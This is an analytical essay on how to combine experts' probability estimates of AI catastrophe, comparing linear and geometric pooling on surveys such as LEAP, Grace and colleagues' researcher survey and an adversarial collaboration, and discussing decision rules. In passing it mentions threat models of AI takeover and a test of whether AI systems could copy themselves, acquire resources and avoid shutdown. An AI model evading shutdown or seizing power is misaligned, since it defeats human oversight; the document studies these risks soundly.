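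The central axiom, independence on premises, makes the pooled probability of each premise depend only on the probabilities the members assign to that premise. Dietrich and List restrict eventwise independence to premises because they object to applying it to combined events. A person's reasoning starts from premises, so their opinions about other events should add nothing relevant to the pooled probability of a premise.

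They prove that if the premises are logically connected in certain ways, a group that satisfies this axiom and preserves agreement must pool every premise linearly and keep each member's weight the same across premises.

The theory doesn't justify multiplying pooled steps. Dietrich and List say that to find the probability of both rain and heat, a group needs an estimate of their correlation as well as their separate probabilities, and that it could get this estimate by pooling its members' views. In the two-expert example, pooling the steps separately to 50% each allows any probability from 0% to 50% for both together. The 25% figure assumes no correlation, while the 41% from averaging the experts' complete opinions implies a correlation of 0.64. Premise-based pooling is compatible with either figure.

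Pooling is harder when people agree on the conclusion for opposite reasons, like the two experts who both said 9%. Dietrich and List warn that agreement about a combined event can be "spurious" if people don't agree on its basis. This is a good reason to look at the steps when each expert might be right about one and wrong about the other. But when the steps come from rival threat models, combining one expert's first step with the other's second produces a view that neither model supports, so the analyst should keep each expert's steps together.

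### Asking for the risk in each scenario

Only one scenario for AI progress will happen, so an expert's overall risk estimate is the average of their estimates for each scenario, weighted by how likely they think it is. The same formula averages over rival models, but here every expert can estimate the risk in every scenario, including those they consider unlikely. This separates disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how dangerous it would be.

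The Forecasting Research Institute used scenarios in Wave 9 of LEAP, its regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probabilities for such a catastrophe caused by AI:

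| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the risk is more than twelve times as high by 2030, and five times as high by 2050 and by 2100. Both optimists and pessimists explained that faster progress would leave governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before an event could kill a tenth of humanity.

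The scenarios describe progress only up to 2030, so the 2% is not the risk in a century without powerful AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the previous wave, in which the median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if so, expected this to happen in 2050. Experts who give low risks in the slow scenario may therefore be counting on extra time to prepare for AGI rather than on AGI never arriving.

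If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, and $w$ were the probability of rapid progress, the overall risk by 2100 would be:

$$P(C) = (1-w)\times 2\% + w\times 10\%$$

A 20% chance of rapid progress gives a total risk of 3.6%, and an 80% chance gives 8.4%. LEAP's first wave, in 2025, also described a moderate scenario. Respondents on average gave slow progress 28% and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for moderate. If the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the total risk is between 3.8% and 7.8%.

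But the question asked what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario was the best match, so those percentages were not the experts' own probabilities for the scenarios. Someone certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute reworded the result after critics pointed this out, to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

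The 2025 answers are also out of date. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Anyone combining the scenarios now should probably give rapid progress more weight than the panel first did.

Even with good weights, putting medians into the formula can give a result that doesn't match the median expert's overall risk. Consider three invented experts, each of whom is perfectly consistent:

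| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 10% | 0.1% | 10% | 1.1% |
| Second expert | 50% | 2% | 2% | 2.0% |
| Third expert | 90% | 5% | 40% | 36.5% |
| Median | 50% | 2% | 10% | 2.0% |
| Average | 50% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 13.2% |

Combining the median answers gives 6%, although the median overall risk is 2%. The three medians come from different people. The 10% comes from the first expert, who thinks rapid progress unlikely, and the 2% from the second, who thinks the speed of progress makes no difference to the risk.

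Combining the averages also fails, giving 9.9% when the average overall risk is 13.2%. As in a chain of steps, this happens because the expert who most expects rapid progress also considers it more dangerous than the others do. If all three gave rapid progress a 50% chance, combining the averages would give the correct result, but combining the medians would still give 6% when the median overall risk would be 5.05%.

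Medians from LEAP could hide differences of this kind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in forecasts across the panel's questions came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from uncertainty within individual experts' forecasts.

The institute avoided this problem in another Wave 9 result. To find AI's share of the total risk of catastrophe from any cause, it divided each respondent's AI risk by their total risk and then took the median, which was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Similarly, to estimate overall AI risk, an analyst would need each respondent's probability for every scenario, and would calculate each person's total before pooling.

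## What the rules give on real surveys of AI risk

To pool overall estimates properly, an analyst needs every respondent's answer, but reports on AI risk surveys usually give only a median, a mean and some measure of spread. These are enough to apply the pooling rules exactly in some cases and roughly in others.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the largest survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they questioned researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 1,321 of them gave a probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The experts' median was 3%, and Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives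 the superforecasters' median as 0.38%.

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its adversarial collaboration between sceptics and people concerned about AI, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The most recent answers come from February 2026, when 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

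| Group and question | Reported figures | Linear pool (calculated) | Geometric pool (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | 16.2% | Undefined |
| Tournament, extinction by 2100 | Medians 0.38% and 3% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Collaboration at the start, by 2100 | Medians 0.10% and 25% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| Collaboration at the end, by 2100 | Medians 0.12% and 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
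| Collaboration, wider harms over 1,000 years | Medians 30% and 40% | 35.0% | 34.8% |
| AI safety leaders, by 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34.1% | 34.1% | About 31% |

A survey's reported mean is the linear pool of its answers with equal weights. The tournament and collaboration figures pool two group medians with equal weights, which can differ from pooling every participant. The safety leaders' geometric pool is an estimate from their quartiles. A quarter of them answered in each of the ranges 5–14%, 14–25%, 25–50% and 50–95%. Placing everyone at the middle of their range gives a mean of 34.8%, close to the actual mean, and a geometric pool of 31%.

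The two rules nearly agree on the safety leaders' mostly moderate answers but differ sevenfold on the collaboration's opening forecasts.

### The researchers' zeros

The researchers' mean answer was 16.2%, and a second random sample of the same size would probably give a mean within about two points of that. But the mean depends mostly on the people who gave high answers. The half who answered 5% or less contribute at most 2.5 of the 16.2 points, so if all of them had said 0%, the linear pool would still be at least 13.7%.

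The geometric pool is undefined because, as Kauk notes, answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so at least one respondent in 20, about 66 people, must have answered 0% or a number that rounds to it.

How much the choice of floor matters depends on how many zeros there are. Suppose a share $s$ of the answers are zeros, and the floor has odds of $\varepsilon$. If $G$ is the geometric mean of everyone else's odds, the pooled odds are:

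$$o = \varepsilon^{s}\,G^{1-s}$$

If 10% of the answers are zeros, making $\varepsilon$ a thousand times smaller multiplies the pooled odds by $1000^{-0.1}$, or about one half. The same change lowers the odds by 29% if 5% of the answers are zeros, and by 75% if 20% are.

An invented group of 20 people shows roughly what this means for the survey. Two of them say 0%. The others say 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% (twice), 2%, 5% (four times), 10% (three times), 20% (twice), 30%, 50%, 70% and 80%. Their mean is 16.2% and their median is 5%, and their answers are spread about as widely as the researchers' were. Replacing the two zeros with 0.1% gives a geometric pool of 5.0%. Using one in a million instead gives 2.6%, and one in a billion 1.3%. Leaving those two people out gives 7.6%.

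Many other sets of answers would fit the published statistics, so the researchers' true figures could differ somewhat. Still, how an analyst treats a tenth of the group can change the result almost sixfold. The raw data are public, so anyone can count the zeros exactly, but a count can't show whether someone who typed "0" meant one in a thousand, meant one in a billion, or didn't take the question seriously.

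### How the wording changes the pool

Grace and colleagues asked about extreme outcomes in four ways. They gave each respondent one of the first three questions below at random, and put the fourth to nearly everyone:

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Will human inability to control advanced AI cause it? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
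| Will future AI advances cause it within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| If AI matches humans at every task, will the long-run result be extremely bad? | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

A catastrophe caused by losing control of AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely than the broader event. Yet the median estimate for it is twice as high, and the mean is 3.2 percentage points higher. A difference in means that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Nobody saw both questions, so no respondent was inconsistent. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

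Adding a 100-year deadline lowered the mean by only 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. Perhaps most people who worry about AI expect any catastrophe to come within a century.

The fourth question had the largest effect. Respondents assumed that AI would reach human level and divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The mean for "extremely bad" was only 9.0%, little more than half the mean for the first question, even though assuming human-level AI should raise the risk if anything, and "extremely bad" could cover more than extinction and disempowerment. Dividing 100% among the outcomes may have made people think harder about the alternatives.

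Whether researchers seem to have become less worried also depends on the question. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9.0%, while the mean for the first question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

The median was 5% on three of the four questions, so it looks much more stable than the linear pool. Part of that stability probably comes from respondents favoring round numbers. If many of them answer exactly 5%, opinions on either side can shift a good deal before the median changes.

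Wording can matter far more than this to people with less practice in using probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI in two formats. Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower in the format that included examples of low-probability events. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' quantitative training might reduce this effect. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, so further examples of risks would probably not lower their answers drastically.

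A format that encourages very small answers would affect the geometric pool most. Suppose a quarter of a group would say 1% when typing a percentage but 0.001% after seeing a list of rare events. Switching from the first format to the second would lower the linear pool by a quarter of a percentage point and divide the geometric pool's odds by 5.6.

The definition of catastrophe also differs between surveys. The 272 experts in Noetel's study gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. Hurricane Katrina passed the damage threshold, so the experts could give these estimates and still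 put the risk of extinction below 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe much more strictly, as either extinction or a collapse that left the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. If AI systems took power permanently but left billions of people alive in a rich economy, that would be a catastrophe under the questions put to the researchers and safety leaders, but not under this definition. The difference matters in practice because one of the safety leaders put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

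### Two camps that barely moved

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants because the two groups disagreed strongly about AI risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

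By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but the median sceptic had moved only from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%, so the disagreement was probably not just a misunderstanding. Some of that movement had little to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

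The linear pool fell from 12.6% to 10.1%, while the geometric pool fell only from 1.8% to 1.7%. On the log-odds scale, the sceptics' rise of 0.02 percentage points offset nearly two thirds of the concerned group's fall of five percentage points. A reader who thinks the concerned group's fall matters far more than the sceptics' rise has a reason to prefer the linear pool here.

The multiplicative pool again depends heavily on the assumed prior. The opening forecasts combine to 0.03% with a prior of 50%, 0.6% with a prior of 5%, and 25% with a prior of 0.1%.

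A single median for all 22 people would be as unstable as the median of any panel split into two camps. Adding one person to either camp would move it to the edge of that camp's range.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. If there were no such finding by 2030, the concerned group would be reassured, because AI would have advanced for years without showing these abilities.

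Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. If each further crux removed the same fraction of the remaining gap, it would take 13 of them to halve it. It would probably take more, because the answers would be correlated. For example, an AI system that can evade shutdown is also more likely to pass other tests of dangerous ability.

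The small effect has a less dramatic explanation. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* points out that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find a single question that would bring them together, because if there were one, they would already disagree less. The search also covered only questions that would be answered by 2030. The result therefore shows that the two sides don't expect near-term evidence to settle their dispute, though later evidence still might.

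In the larger tournament, experts and superforecasters also failed to materially change each other's views, despite having four months and incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025). The experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. These are much closer together than the collaboration's medians, so the choice of rule matters less, with a linear pool of 1.7% and a geometric pool of 1.1%. However, seven participants put the risk at exactly zero, so a geometric pool of everyone's answers would again need a floor.

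### Rival models or a range of opinion?

Whether the linear pool suits these surveys depends partly on whether the respondents were reasoning from rival models.

The collaboration's two groups started from different worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the record of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct, as humans did to large mammals on most continents, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. A commenter on the results suggested that the concerned group might rely more on such arguments because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record.

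The concerned group and the sceptics gave different headline numbers, but the median participant in each group thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100. The groups disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

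The sceptics put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in human well-being. The linear and geometric pools of these two estimates differ by 0.2 percentage points. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon AI could do severe harm and what form it would take. The sceptics' 0.12% estimate covers only this century, and they take the longer-term danger seriously, so it would be a mistake to treat that figure as the risk in a world where AI remains controllable for ever.

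Field gives more direct evidence about threat models. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, then read one of four passages and rated the statements again. Three passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not discuss extinction or human-level AI. The warnings changed opinions very little, and all four passages had similar effects. Field takes this as a sign that respondents have robust and distinct worldviews. But only 87 people got this far in the survey, about 22 per passage, and a few minutes' reading is a weak test of whether someone can change their mind.

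Other answers in the survey don't fit two separate camps. While 43% of respondents agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both statements. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and often hears estimates of 50% could reasonably agree with both, but would belong to neither the "controllable tool" camp nor the "uncontrollable agent" camp. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that the risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

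Grace and colleagues' much larger survey also found many people between the extremes. When respondents divided 100% probability among five possible outcomes of human-level AI, 64% of them gave some to both the best and the worst. Nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least 5% to an extremely bad one.

Most AI researchers therefore seem to report an overall probability that already allows for several models. A government that adopts their 16.2% also adopts the weights they gave those models, although nobody asked them what the weights were. The collaboration comes closer to a dispute between two models, so a government using its results has to choose the weights itself. The organisers deliberately recruited equal numbers from each side, so the group sizes are no reason to weight the models equally.

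### Who gets asked

The choice of people to survey can matter as much as the choice of rule. Replacing the AI researchers with the safety leaders raises the median estimate from 5% to 25% and the mean from 16.2% to 34.1%. Switching from the median to the mean roughly triples the researchers' figure and raises the safety leaders' by about a third.

An audience at Harvard University gave even higher answers. Before a public event on AI risk, its members answered a question adapted from the researchers' survey, and their mean was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Their median fell in the range from 40% to 60%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, but the paper lists other possible reasons for the difference. The Harvard question included a remark about AI development being unimpeded, respondents chose from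 ranges instead of typing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers answered. The safety leaders also answered in 2026, so some of their extra concern may reflect newer AI systems. (The 241 language models that Kauk questioned, with a median of 10%, fall between the researchers and the safety leaders.)

The safety leaders are a highly selected group. The organisers invited people who work on existential risk, and people who think AI poses little danger seldom make a career of reducing that danger. The published results cover only those who agreed to share their answers. One critic estimated that the people invited represented only about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

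Even within this group, opinion was split in a way the median doesn't show. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, but a second cluster was at 50% and above, and nine of the 59 respondents said 70% or more. If those nine had all said 30% instead, the median would still be 25%, but the mean would fall by at least six percentage points.

The safety leaders don't all share the loss-of-control model, so their answers shouldn't be treated as the risk under that model in an average over rival models. Almost three quarters of them wanted the field to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to take power, and on average they leaned slightly towards putting less into preventing takeover by AI systems themselves. Those who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation between the expected date and the risk was only −0.25, so the expected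 speed of progress doesn't explain much of their disagreement.

Results can also depend on how the "experts" were selected. The tournament's experts had a median of 3% for extinction, while the collaboration's concerned experts started at 25% for extinction or unrecoverable collapse. The broader definition may explain some of the eightfold difference, but the collaboration had deliberately sought out worried people. Combining experts and superforecasters at equal weights gives 1.7% for the tournament and 12.6% for the collaboration.

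Grace and colleagues took more care to reach a broad group. They invited every author at the six venues whose address they could find, described the topic only vaguely and offered $50 for taking part. Fewer than half of the respondents answered the main extinction question because the organisers assigned questions at random. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the group behind the survey, says that at least 95% of respondents answered each of the two types of question that mentioned extinction. This rules out the possibility that only the most worried respondents answered.

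Only 15% of the people invited took part, so the result could have been quite different if everyone had replied. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that nonresponse had distorted the results and found no large effect, but they couldn't ask the other 85% for their opinions. The linear pool for everyone invited would be 6.7% if the nonrespondents would have averaged 5%, and 19.4% if they would have averaged 20%. That range is much wider than the sampling error, which is roughly one percentage point either way.

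The median was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. Giving the first group more weight would assume that thinking about a question improves the answer, but Grace and colleagues warn that people may also think more about AI because it already worries them. The same doubt applies to the safety leaders, who have presumably thought about the question more than almost anyone.

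If an analyst put the 1,321 researchers and the 59 safety leaders in one pool and weighted every person equally, the mean would be 17.0%, less than a percentage point above the researchers' own mean, because there are so many more researchers. Weighting the two groups equally would give about 25%. Neither weighting is based on an estimate of which group is more likely to be right.

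## Decisions, and alternatives to a single number

A 1% risk of catastrophe may be too small to justify halting a technology but large enough to justify a research programme. Officials choosing between such policies need to know how each policy would turn out under each threat model, and a pooled probability can hide that.

### Calculating first and combining afterwards

Toby Ord, who objects to using the geometric pool for every purpose, describes a choice between a certain 10 and a gamble that pays 500 or nothing. One expert gives the gamble a 10% chance of paying and another gives it 0.1%. The linear pool is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25, more than the certain 10. The geometric pool is 1.04%, which makes the gamble worth about 5, so the certain 10 is better.

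Ord thinks taking the gamble is the right choice. If the more pessimistic expert put the chance of winning at one in a billion, someone using the geometric pool would decline the gamble even for a prize of 500,000, although the other expert, whom they trust equally, puts the chance at 10%.

The linear pool can also go wrong. In another of Ord's examples, two experts put an institution's annual chance of failing at 10% and 0.1%. Its expected lifespan is 10 years if the first expert is right and 1,000 years if the second is, which averages 505 years. Pooling the annual probabilities first gives a lifespan of about 20 years with the linear pool and about 100 with the geometric pool.

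The mistake is to keep the pooled annual risk fixed, as happens when someone compounds such a risk over ten years. After 20 years without a failure, the pooled risk should have fallen from 5.05% to 1.2%.

Let $V(p_i)$ be the value of an option if expert $i$ is right, and let $w_i$ be the probability that this expert is right. The option's expected value is:

$$\sum_i w_i\,V(p_i)$$

Pooling the probabilities first replaces this with the value at a single probability. With the linear pool, the two agree when value is linear in the probability, as it is in the gamble. For the institution, a single annual probability of 0.198%, the harmonic mean of the two reports, gives 505 years. No pooling rule can therefore produce one number that suits both decisions.

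Policies on AI raise a further problem, because a policy's effect also depends on the threat model. Imagine a programme that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably. For the invented panel of three, it might have these effects:

| Threat model | Risk of catastrophe | Share of risk removed | Percentage points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable technology | 0.1% | 0% | 0 |
| Misuse or conflict | 5% | 0% | 0 |
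| Loss of control | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Average | 18.4% | 3.3% | 1.7 |

The programme removes 1.7 percentage points of risk on average. Multiplying the average risk by the average share removed gives only 0.6 points. A government that would pay for the programme only if it removed at least one point would wrongly reject it based on the second figure, even though it had pooled the risk correctly.

A single number also can't show how much it would be worth to find out which expert is right. In Ord's gamble, someone who found out before choosing would take the gamble if the optimistic expert was right, and the certain 10 otherwise. That strategy is worth 30 on average, compared with 25.25 for choosing now, so the information is worth up to 4.75. If both experts had said 5.05%, the combined probability would be the same, but finding out which one was right would be worth nothing.

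A defender of the geometric pool objected to converting each expert's forecast into an expected lifespan before combining, because this discards information about how uncertain the forecast is. The defender also argued that a best estimate shouldn't depend on what someone plans to do with it. On this view, the spread of the experts' opinions matters mainly for judging how far new information could move the estimate.

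Ord agreed that the ideal method would use the whole distribution of estimates. The two positions are compatible if we combine complete forecasts of when the institution will fail. Averaging the two experts' forecasts gives one forecast that anyone can use for any purpose, in which the institution's expected lifespan is 505 years. The error comes from reducing that forecast to one annual probability.

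### A board that is certain to lose money

In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2015) ask how a group whose members want the same thing but believe different things should act. Their example is the board of Acme Corp, which cares only about the company's expected profit. Half the board gives an anvil factory a two-thirds chance of success and a balloon factory a one-third chance, and the other half reverses those figures. Everyone thinks the factories would succeed or fail independently. The board acts on the average of its members' probabilities, so it gives each factory a 50% chance.

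A stockbroker offers the board a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both halves of the board give this a probability of 5/9, so the bet has an expected profit of about $560, and the board takes it. A year later, the anvil factory fails. The stockbroker now offers a bet that costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The average probability of that is still 50%, so the expected profit is $500 and the board accepts again.

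The board has now paid $38,000, and exactly one of its bets will pay $37,000, so it will lose $1,000. If the anvils had succeeded, the stockbroker would have offered a bet on the balloons succeeding, and the board would still have lost $1,000. The board's rule would commit it to the bets even if the stockbroker had explained the plan in advance.

A linear pool is consistent at any one time, so this loss requires bets at two different times. The loss happens because the board keeps equal weights after the anvils fail. The half that expected the failure gave it twice the probability the other half did, so its weight should rise to two thirds. That half is also optimistic about balloons, so the pooled probability that the balloon factory fails falls to 4/9. This makes the $18,000 bet worth about $16,400, and the board should refuse it.

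Russell and colleagues don't consider this kind of reweighting, because they look for a fixed rule that depends only on the members' current probabilities. Under their geometric rule, the board avoids the loss by turning down the original bet, even though every member thought it was a good one. The rule gives each of the four possible combinations of success and failure a probability of 25%, so the chance that exactly one factory succeeds is 50% and the bet loses money on average.

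Russell and colleagues prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. For two people, no fixed rule can treat them equally, always preserve their agreement about single events, and give the same result whether pooling comes before or after they learn that an event has happened. They also prove that weighted geometric rules are the only ones that meet this learning condition, treat all possible worlds alike, and change smoothly with the members' opinions. This result supports geometric pooling better than the older theorems do, because it doesn't require full external Bayesianity.

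Governments rarely deal with such stockbrokers, but a government that keeps its weights on rival models fixed can lose money in a similar way, by paying for a policy and later paying to undo it, whatever the evidence turns out to be.

### When the members also want different things

The Acme board agrees about what it wants, but most groups disagree about values as well as probabilities. One natural approach is to combine everyone's probabilities into a group probability and their values into a group value, then choose the option with the highest expected value.

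Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, prove that a procedure that aggregates beliefs and values separately can meet two modest requirements only if it takes the group's beliefs from a single member. The requirements are these: the group must adopt any probabilities that all its members share, and it must never choose an option if everyone prefers another (Pareto optimality).

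In an invented example, two ministers are considering a public AI project that will strengthen either the state or private companies. The first is 90% sure it will strengthen the state, and values a stronger state at +1 and stronger companies at −3. The second is 90% sure it will strengthen companies, and values stronger companies at +1 and a stronger state at −3. Each expects a benefit of 0.6, so both support the project. But their average probability for each outcome is 50%, and their average value for each is −1. A government that averaged their beliefs and values separately would therefore expect a loss of 1 and reject a project that both ministers want.

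Rejecting it may well be sensible, since the ministers agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong about what the project will do. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler escape the impossibility by restricting the Pareto requirement, so that the group has to follow a unanimous preference only when its members agree on the relevant probabilities. The group's beliefs and values must then be weighted averages of its members'. They contrast this result with the impossibility results of Hylland and Zeckhauser and of the economist Philippe Mongin, who reached similar conclusions in a more general theory of individual choice.

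*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) derives a different rule for a group that must maximise expected value at each moment and update by Bayes' theorem over time. Given continuity and a minimal version of the Pareto requirement, the group must average its members' values but pool their beliefs geometrically. In the ministers' case, the geometric pool is also 50%, so this group would reject the project too.

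A government that consults AI experts can avoid much of this problem by asking them for probabilities and leaving value judgments to elected officials, since it has no obligation to satisfy the experts' own preferences. It should be careful with joint recommendations, though. If some experts supported a licensing law because they expected it to slow AI down, and others because they expected it to protect the leading companies from competition, the government would learn little about the risk from their agreement.

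### A number for each model

The simplest alternative to one probability is to publish the risk under each threat model, along with the weight the analyst gives that model. Morgan and Keith prefer to show experts' views separately. Adding weights lets officials calculate an average when they need one for a decision. A reader who thinks the loss-of-control model has only a 10% chance of being right can change its weight and recalculate.

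Officials don't always have to agree on exact weights for the models. The programme in the earlier table lowers the probability of catastrophe by five percentage points under the loss-of-control model and by nothing under the others. If it has to lower the probability by one point on average to be worth its cost, it is worthwhile whenever the loss-of-control model has at least a 20% chance of being right. People who put that chance at 30% and 80% can both support the programme without settling their dispute.

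The same calculation applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's two camps, whose final estimates were 0.12% and 20%. If a precaution is worth taking when the risk is above 1%, it is justified if the concerned camp has at least a 4.4% chance of being right.

This format takes more effort, because experts have to estimate the risk within models they reject, and someone still has to defend the weights. It also lets officials quote whichever figure suits them. Leaving out the weights makes the report look more neutral, but everyone who uses it must then supply their own, probably without saying so.

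### Ranges of probability

A group can also adopt a set of probabilities instead of one. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a version in which one person's 20% and another's 40% become a range from 20% to 40%. Under this approach, the panel's range would run from 0.1% to 50%.

Reporting a range of probabilities avoids several of the conflicts between axioms. The machine learning researcher and the biosecurity specialist both put catastrophe at 20.2%, so their range would contain only 20.2%, however finely a survey divided the kinds of catastrophe. The experts who said 1% and 50% before the news that multiplied everyone's odds by 4 would have a range of 3.9% to 80% after it, whether the analyst updates before or after collecting the reports. Defenders of this approach therefore question the assumption that a group of rational people must have one probability.

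But a range often doesn't determine what to do. In Ord's gamble, a probability between 0.1% and 10% makes the gamble worth between 0.5 and 50, and the certain 10 lies in between. Someone who wants the best worst case should take the certain 10, but someone who wants to limit their largest possible regret should take the gamble, because refusing it could leave them 40 worse off and accepting it only 9.5. Using a range therefore replaces the choice between pooling rules with a choice between decision rules, which lead to the same two answers.

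A range also depends only on the most extreme experts. Nine people at 1% and one at 50% produce the same range as one person at 1% and nine at 50%. Grey and Segerie's public list would give a range from 0% to 99.9%, which rules out almost nothing. Ordinary evidence could never raise the lower end, because updating on evidence multiplies the odds, and odds of zero stay at zero.

### Belief and plausibility

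Lohn argues that a probability of AI catastrophe mixes randomness with ignorance, and that ignorance is by far the larger part. In Lohn's example, someone has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. A person asked for a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three sides they saw has a star.

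Belief measures the strength of the evidence for an outcome. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it, and ignorance is plausibility minus belief. An expert's view therefore consists of three numbers that add up to 1: evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance.

Experts with very different views can end up with the same probability. Lohn's method of conversion gives 25% for an expert who assigns 0.25 to catastrophe, 0.75 against it and 0 to ignorance, and also for one who assigns 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The plausibility of catastrophe is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second.

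Lohn also shows that the sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration could have had the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, even though their initial estimates were 0.1% and 25%. They would then disagree only about how much evidence there was against it. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the two groups about it.

To combine two experts who say 15% and 20%, the analyst first decides what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they are evidence against catastrophe, the analyst multiplies the experts' numbers for each pair of answers:

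- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%, for both belief and plausibility. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn's other cases treat some or all of the remainder as ignorance from the start:

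| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

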